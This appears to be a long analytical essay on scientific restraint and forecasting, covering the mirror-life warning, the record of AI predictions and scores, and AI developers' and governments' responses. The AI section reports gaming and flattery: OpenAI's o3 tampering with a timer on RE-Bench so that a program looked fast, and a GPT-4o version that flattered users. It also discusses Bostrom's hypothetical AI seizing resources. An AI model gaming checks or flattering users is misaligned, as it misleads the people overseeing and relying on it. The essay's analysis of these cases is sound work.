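Mirror life, which nobody has made, would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary living things. In December 2024 a group of scientists, some of whom had been working towards it, warned that mirror bacteria might kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale, and asked their colleagues never to create them. Nobody knows yet whether they were right, so we can't yet tell from this case whether restraint works. We can, however, study their decision without the hindsight that distorts the older cases.

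### What the scientists are afraid of

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Both forms have the same parts in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. Every known organism builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the opposite. On its own, it would work as well as its natural counterpart, because its parts would all fit one another. It could never evolve from existing life, because existing life would have to reverse all its molecules at once.

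Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror germ, whose molecules would have reversed shapes. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably lead to antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed it. Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might not be able to eat them. Adamala and her co-authors compared mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few natural enemies, and could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

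At Asilomar in 1975, biologists answered a similar fear by proposing weakened bacteria that could not live outside a laboratory. Adamala and colleagues doubt this would be enough for mirror life. Safeguards can fail through accident or evolution, and once someone had made a harmless mirror bacterium, others could remove its safeguards. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across the whole living world.

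### How the researchers changed their minds

The first warning about mirror life came in 1992, after a team made the first mirror-image protein. Chemists pointed out in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes their advice that "the synthesisers of life" should consider such matters in detail before getting started. The warning was brief and had little effect for about 30 years.

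According to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. That year the foundation made two grants for work towards mirror cells, worth nearly $4 million according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

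The doubts came from outside this group. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks, and in 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study them, including mirror life. He grew more worried as he read. Over dinner in February 2022, he explained his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman, hoping for the same, asked ecologists and immunologists, but none of them could find a mistake.

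Relman and the chemist Jack Szostak then worked with a group that looked for one systematically. Through late 2023 and early 2024, the group asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 funding, became convinced that the danger was real and was embarrassed not to have seen it first. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the earlier steps of an immune response, because the cells that first detect an invader also rely on chiral receptors. Glass said the arguments made him feel ill, because his work of the past 20 years might have been leading toward the catastrophe.

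Mirror life is one of the clearest examples of humility among these cases. Adamala and Glass turned against a goal they had worked towards, and the group invited people to prove its fear wrong before publishing it. But humility alone did not uncover the danger. The people at the 2019 meeting missed it largely because those who might have spotted it were not there, and the search began only when Coefficient Giving, which had no stake in the technology, paid for it. Research on the dangers of leaded petrol had no such funder for 40 years. Coefficient Giving isn't neutral, though, since it looks for catastrophic risks. It also helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that now convenes much of the debate, so critics with other sources of money would be useful.

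### What the warning asked for

Thirty-eight scientists signed the article in *Science*, and a 299-page technical report accompanied it. The signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to a 2025 article by two of them in Think Global Health. Before publication, members of the group briefed the White House, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and several research funders.

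They thought the technology was at least a decade away, and the usual estimate is 10 to 30 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) gave the same range. A forecast deserves some suspicion when its predicted date keeps moving back, but two years is too short a time to count that against this one.

The signatories wanted a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and they wanted funders to state clearly that they would not pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making certain major components, such as a complete mirror genome, and suggested monitoring sales of some mirror-image chemicals. They asked for no new limits on research into mirror molecules for medicine. These recommendations were to hold unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. That condition reversed the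 burden of proof in Robert Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol.

### Twenty-seven entreaties and no law

In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for a summit called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", 50 years after the original conference. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told NPR that a meeting like the one in 1975 could hardly happen again, because only a tiny number of people did such work then and the tools are now cheap and widespread.

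After the summit, participants spent three months drafting "entreaties", and the organisers published each one that at least 10 per cent of attendees endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* puts the total at 27. One condemned biological weapons, a subject the 1975 organisers had excluded. Another covered artificial intelligence in biology, and a discussion group on that theme considered Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but within a month of its publication a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

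Because the threshold for inclusion was about 30 people, the collection is more a record of concerns than an agreement. Nearly 100 people signed the entreaty on mirror life, which called for nobody to create such life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks.

The Institut Pasteur in Paris held a conference in June 2025, and the US National Academies published workshop proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* proposed a global forum to define red lines. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other American funders said they would not pay for research leading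 to mirror organisms. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

These statements are not binding, and no government appears to have passed a law against creating mirror life. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* described a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of mirror DNA as still under consideration. That month, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged the United States to start work on legislation and treaties because both take a long time. Around the start of 2026, forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 45 per cent chance that agencies in the United States, the European Union or Britain would place mirror biology under formal oversight for misuse by the end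 of 2030.

Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity expert, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not even declared a moratorium on research that leads directly to mirror life, which seemed to him "a simple ask". Biologists achieved a moratorium in 1974 with a single letter, but they had experiments to stop. The signatories of the 2024 warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, so a formal halt seems less urgent.

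### Whether the danger is overstated

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says mirror organisms are far beyond current science. One expert in Cara (2026), *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, dismisses the threat because nobody has come close to making mirror life. This objection is weak because the signatories also thought the technology was distant and gave that as a reason to act now.

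David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the biology. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argued that several common antibiotics do not depend on chirality, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. Other critics note that the immune system already recognises both left- and right-handed forms of glycans, which are carbohydrates found in germs and people. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly and probably not survive well.

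Fady's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, and WHO also expects treatment to be limited to a few drugs. It is less certain whether the bacteria could evade the immune system. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* points out that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. Experiments with mirror molecules could remove some of the doubt, but nobody can observe how a whole mirror bacterium would behave without making one.

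Restraint can make sense even if the sceptics are probably right. By the rule applied to swine flu, precaution is worthwhile when the probability of disaster times the loss avoided exceeds the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that giving up mirror bacteria would cost the world $1 billion in lost knowledge and avoid $10 trillion of damage if the fears are correct. Precaution would then be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above one in 10,000. Someone could agree with most of what Perrin says and still put the chance higher than that.

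Esvelt goes further, telling Ornes that no small fraction of the economy is worth risking humanity's entire future. Taken literally, that would justify banning any chemistry even remotely connected to mirror life. A restriction is only worth as much as the danger it removes, so it matters a lot which chemistry is restricted.

### Where to draw the line

Hardly anyone wants to stop work on individual mirror molecules. They cannot reproduce, and they may make good drugs because the body is slow to break them down. At a roundtable in January 2025, the British Government Office for Science (2025) distinguished mirror components from anything that can copy itself, and warned that banning all mirror components could end useful research. Sebastian Oehm, a signatory who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, thinks the debate is easier than most because the molecules are very useful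 and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the opposite.

The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Adamala thinks it is the natural place to stop. Zhu wants to develop one because it might make medicines more efficiently than chemical methods, and he sees a large gap between a mirror ribosome and a living organism. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Oehm argues against drawing the line just before the final bad outcome, because the world would then be at risk if anyone crossed it even slightly.

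Oehm's argument is sound for a danger that nobody could reverse, but drawing the line earlier also means giving up more. Banning mirror bacteria would sacrifice very little, whereas banning mirror ribosomes might sacrifice useful drugs to prevent a danger that the ribosomes may never lead to. Perrin's and Ellington's doubts about the biology therefore matter much more for the ribosomes than for the bacteria.

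### Whether the warning adds to the danger

In 1939 Leo Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about a dangerous discovery, whereas the mirror life group published nearly 300 pages about theirs. Publicity could bring the idea to people who would never have thought of it. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the warning, is quoted in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* as saying that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could start from what is already in print.

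The argument for publicizing the risk is that well-meaning researchers were heading towards mirror life without seeing the danger. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online post from December 2024, says the threat is avoidable only if it is common knowledge. Glass's account of the 2019 meeting supports the argument. He says that chemists did not know how far biologists had got with synthetic cells, and biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become.

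Kalra and colleagues add that secrecy would fail because the materials and skills exist all over the world, and that it would make rival governments suspicious. They want the United States to commit clearly to never making mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. The atomic scientists' experience supports this, since their silence alerted Soviet physicists. But no one can count how many people a warning has tempted, so the harm from publicity remains unknown.

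Research into the danger raises a similar problem. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank where Fady works, has tried to address it by listing questions that scientists can study without making mirror life easier to create.

### Restraint while it is cheap

The scientists who gave up mirror bacteria had little to lose except an ambition. Szostak explains in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that people once saw mirror cells as factories for mirror molecules, but advances in chemistry have made that unnecessary. The other motive was the challenge. No company had a product to defend, few laboratories were involved, and the known American grants totalled less than $4 million. James Smith, who runs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people estimate it would cost roughly $500 million to $1 billion to get from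 here to mirror life. That is far more than an ordinary laboratory could afford, but a government or a large company could afford it.

The Collingridge dilemma implies that it is too early for anyone to know enough about mirror life to justify controlling it. The signatories think they do know enough, because they can reason from what biologists already know about infection and invasive species. If Perrin is right about the immune system, the signatories overestimate their knowledge.

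The conditions that have made restraint easy may not last. Glass told Noema that he can imagine a drug company announcing that its mirror life is completely safe and asking everyone to trust its containment. Kalra and her co-authors think others might pursue mirror life because they reject the warnings or want a weapon. They also write that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell. But the two signatories in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had that goal in 2025, so the laboratories' statements may predate the warning.

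So far, nobody has given up anything they were able to build. In 1974, by contrast, biologists stopped experiments they could already run. The comparable test for mirror life will come only when somebody has both the means and a reason to make it. If mirror life still does not exist in 2050, it will be hard to tell whether people held back or found it too difficult. If the organisms would have been harmless, people may never find out that the precaution was unnecessary.

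Waiting for better evidence before regulating is risky here because Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable early signs, and the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. A ban is more corrigible in Collingridge's sense, since governments can lift it but might never be able to remove a mirror bacterium from the wild. To lift it sensibly, they would need to know what evidence should change their minds. Ford's officials never agreed on this in 1976, and the article in *Science* does not say which results would be reassuring enough. Conversely, Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, asks people who think it is too early for rules what the signs of that are.

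## Artificial intelligence: what was predicted and how the predictions fared

Artificial intelligence exists, unlike mirror life, so we can check predictions about it. People have been predicting for 75 years what it will do. Many recent forecasts include dates and probabilities, so we can tell who was wrong, in which direction and by how much.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that once machines began to think, they would soon outdo people. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (reprinted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012).

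Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how people might lose control of machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that a machine could do more than its makers had put into it, which many people assumed was impossible. His example was a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its strategy using the record of past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

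Wiener feared that such machines would work too fast for anyone to correct them in time, and that they would pursue the goal people gave them even if it was not the one people had in mind. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight from war games might sacrifice the nation's survival for "a nominal victory on points."

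The British statistician I. J. Good added a reason to expect sudden change. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

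Good expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network that learned by positive and negative reinforcement. It would be fluent in ordinary language, and people would ask it to translate and to write prose and poetry at high speed. He wrote this in the early 1960s, and it describes today's language models well. Hindsight makes it easy to forget his less accurate ideas, such as his suggestion to connect the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters. He also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000.

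None of the three described a machine that learns mainly by reading. Wiener's program learned from records of games, and Good thought that teaching his machine would resemble teaching a child. Language mattered to Good because it would let the instructor teach quickly. Developers instead trained today's models on enormous amounts of text that people had written for one another, then sold them to the public. More than a billion people now use AI. The early writers pictured a machine with an owner or an instructor, and did not consider what would happen if a large share of humanity talked to one every week.

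### Optimists who were decades early

Other pioneers expected progress to come faster than it did. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Wiener also expected change too soon. In an old newspaper interview reprinted by the blog Afflictor, he predicted that robot factories would become established in "10 or 20 years".

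Some early forecasts were accurate. Wiener reported in 1960 that friends working on chess programs expected master-level play in 10 to 25 years. He made no forecast of his own because he was not a chess expert. According to a modern annotation to his paper, reaching that level took roughly 23 years.

Sceptics made mistakes too. According to Good, B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Bowden had not thought of a machine that would improve itself.

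By 1985, so many predictions about AI had missed their deadlines that there was good reason to ask forecasters for predictions that others could score. Most of the warnings about AI did not depend on a date, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss them because of the missed deadlines, though a reasonable person could have dismissed the whole subject.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write the forecast as a probability *p* between 0 and 1. Let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is

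(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so she cannot improve it by exaggerating or hedging.

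The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The institute's later review of the questions that have resolved, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved. Three of the outcomes are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table adds the Brier score for each forecast, treating each outcome as a yes-or-no event.

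| Outcome | Experts | Brier score | Superforecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU result | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

Both groups did worse than someone who said 50 per cent every time, and the superforecasters did much worse than the experts. But the comparison is a little unfair, because it includes only things that happened. A forecaster who expected all of these and ten other breakthroughs that never happened would still score very well in this table.

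Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 resolved questions, out of 172 in the tournament. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but they were too optimistic about progress in weapons and green technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula.

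### What researchers and enthusiasts expected

Surveys of AI researchers usually cover "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave even odds of this by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, researchers gave even odds by 2047. Neither date can be checked yet, but the 13-year shift in one year shows that the earlier estimate was not very firm.

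*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) had already warned against relying on such surveys, because the questions are often ambiguous and respondents have no training in forecasting. The answers show that experts disagree, but not who is right or what would change their minds.

Forecasts for a single year are more useful because they can be checked quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10 per cent chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

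| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
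| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters expected faster progress on software than occurred and slower progress on hacking and computer use, but they were almost exactly right on mathematics and AI research tasks. Although they were more excited about AI than almost anyone else, they expected only about half the revenue that the three companies reached. Part of that error came from an out-of-date starting figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure, as the bolder respondents expected, would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

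The forecasts for hacking were wrong because many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, which would draw scrutiny to their models.

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates computer programming and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a later self-assessment, calls progress on SWE-bench "surprisingly slow", as the scenario had predicted a score of 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. Across categories, progress was 58 to 66 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. Averaging the individual predictions gives a higher figure of 75 per cent, which the self-assessment treats as a worse measure.

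If progress continues at about 65 per cent of the pace AI 2027 predicted, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Its forecasters also expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moves the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They predicted faster progress than occurred, and published the size of their error. Few of the people who called the scenario absurd had written down a predicted pace that could be checked.

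In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions and finds three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade.

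The State of AI Report, which is produced by investors, has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It is good that the predictions are checked, but the 48 per cent hit rate means little without a probability for each one, because anyone can raise a hit rate by predicting easier things.

### The mathematics of 2026

The largest recent surprise was in mathematics. In August and September 2025, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), made forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions of which mathematicians had solved one in 25 years. The experts gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*,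 2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts.

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. Superforecasters then gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous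 problem*).

Some forecasts were low for reasons that had little to do with AI's ability. Several LEAP panelists pointed out that nobody can collect a Millennium prize until two years after publication, so they considered the early dates nearly impossible. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035, but the question required an AI working independently and a peer-reviewed paper. Forecasters may also have underestimated people. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been circulating a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, for months before Alpöge's announcement, and mathematicians are still checking it.

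Other forecasters were wrong about what AI could do. Many who gave low numbers in 2025 said such problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that current kinds of model could not produce. That June, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems, and he was proved wrong within 15 months.

By June 2026, nine months after first estimating AI's effect on society by 2040, the panel's experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

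They have also had to predict when AI would outperform them. In February 2026 the institute published the panel's estimates of when AI would beat superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary left out the nuance of the full report, and argued for combining people with AI. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. AI systems now rival skilled human forecasters, so its argument needs evidence that adding people makes AI forecasts more accurate.

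### Forecasts of harm

Predicting that AI will be able to do something dangerous is easier than predicting that it will hurt anyone. Almost all the scored forecasts are about what AI can do. The closest to a scored forecast of harm is in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, where respondents predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025.

The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting on their own, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 that a 50 per cent forecast on every question would have scored, though three questions is a very small sample.

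The weapons forecast failed because respondents focused on whether a model could invent a truly new kind of threat. They doubted it could, and Epoch AI's reviewer thinks they were right about that. But a model could also reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and respondents didn't expect that to happen so soon.

Even these ratings measure the potential for harm rather than harm that has occurred. Forecasts about a company's own ratings are also hard to score, because the company can change what it rates. The survey's question about persuasion, for example, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

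### The form the harm took

Some of what went wrong in 2025 is close to what Wiener called a "nominal victory on points" in 1960. In June, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated on a task from RE-Bench. The model was told to make a program run faster, and it tampered with the timer so that the program looked fast.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. The company admitted that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. As a result, it had trained the model to win approval when it wanted a helpful assistant. Norbert Wiener had warned of this kind of mistake in 1960, when he wrote that people should be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

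Other harms fit his account badly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, who it believed were working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Claude was doing roughly what the hackers wanted, and the victims were other people. Wiener and Good wrote mainly about machines that defeat their owners' purposes, and their papers hardly mention ordinary criminals and spies, although Wiener did worry about governments automating war.

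The effects on people's private lives differ even more from what the early writers described. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Good had written that ultraintelligent machines would be "feared and respected, and perhaps even loved". People did become attached to AI models, but these models still made elementary mistakes, whereas Good was thinking of a machine far cleverer than any person.

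Later writers had the advantage of seeing language models before the public did. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT, Cremer and Whittlestone warned that such models could corrupt the information people find online and undermine democracy. They proposed watching for "canaries", early milestones on which many later abilities depend. Their warning showed good imagination, but they did not say how large the harm would be or when it would happen, so it is hard to tell how far it has come true.

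People were generally better at predicting how AI would fail than where it would be used. Wiener could work out from a checkers program that a machine would exploit a badly chosen goal, but he could not foresee that companies would offer such machines to schoolchildren as homework helpers and companions.

### Whether the warnings have earned trust

People who take the gravest warnings seriously see this record as a vindication. Turing, Wiener and Good expected machines to match people at intellectual work when many clever people thought it impossible or pointless. Wiener described a kind of misbehaviour that engineers now find in their own tests. Since 2022, forecasts of fast AI progress have generally been closer than those of the cautious superforecasters, even when they overshot, as *AI 2027* did.

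In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing material to do so. After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, said that proving the hypothesis was the result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams presents both this view and the opposite one, that skill at mathematics may not carry over to much else. On the second view, a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

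By Cremer and Whittlestone's standard, proving the hypothesis was a poor early warning sign, because nobody had first worked out which dangerous abilities depend on being able to prove it. In Bostrom's story, the AI also seized resources. AI has now done the mathematics without seizing anything, which is mildly reassuring about current models. But his argument concerned a system powerful enough to take whatever it needed, and no one has tested such a system.

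On a sceptical reading, nothing in the record bears on extinction. *AI 2027* has an ending in which AI wipes out humanity, but the grading of its predictions for 2025 covers matters such as benchmarks and money. The best evidence for this reading comes from the tournament. If people who forecast well in the short run also shared a view about catastrophe, that view would deserve extra weight. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such a link and found correlations close to zero. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted that year's benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later.

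Sceptics are right that a good record of predicting benchmark results does not validate anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction. But the record also doesn't support treating the danger as a fantasy, as sceptics sometimes do. The danger depends partly on how capable AI becomes, and developments since 2022 have considerably weakened the case of forecasters who doubted that it would soon be capable enough to be dangerous. The rest depends on whether people can control such systems. Brier scores cannot settle that in advance, and nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction.

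The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent.

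## Artificial intelligence: what companies and governments did with the warnings

The people who build and regulate AI often say that they might be wrong about it, but that is easy to say. A decision is better evidence of humility if outsiders can check it, somebody can reverse it, and its makers keep to it even when it becomes expensive.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any prompt with several fluent paragraphs. It held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a version about a twelfth the size, then larger ones in May and August, while a few universities studied how people might misuse the model. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

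Many researchers had called the delay a publicity stunt and complained that nobody could reproduce OpenAI's results without the model. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI could not have kept the technique to itself for much longer.

Judging by what happened next, OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model was a false positive, but it did little harm. OpenAI could end the delay at any point, whereas nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so the delay is little evidence of whether the company would hold back a model when doing so would hurt its business.

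The following year OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and sold access to it. A company can correct a model it hosts, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. Hosting is also a good way to make money, and outsiders can examine a hosted model only on the company's terms.

### Why nobody paused in 2023

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind modern AI, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were among the first to sign. More than 30,000 people eventually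 joined them. No major developer announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

The biologists' moratorium of 1974 had worked with 11 signatures. Those 11 were giving up their own experiments, while most signers of the 2023 letter had nothing to stop. The biologists also named two kinds of experiment that any colleague would recognise, but a laboratory cannot be sure that a model is "more powerful than GPT-4", the letter's threshold, until it has trained and tested it. Most biologists depended on a few public funders, while AI companies had private investors who expected them to beat their competitors.

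Szilard's failure in 1939 is a closer match. Joliot-Curie doubted that everyone would keep to a pact and feared losing money and credit if others broke it. An AI executive in 2023 could reasonably have given the same reasons, since nobody had a way to check what a rival was training.

Governments acted, but they did not do what the signatories had asked for. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order was reversible, but Collingridge wanted governments to reverse decisions because of what they had learned, and this reversal resulted from an election. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. In 2025 California required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

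### Thresholds that the companies set themselves

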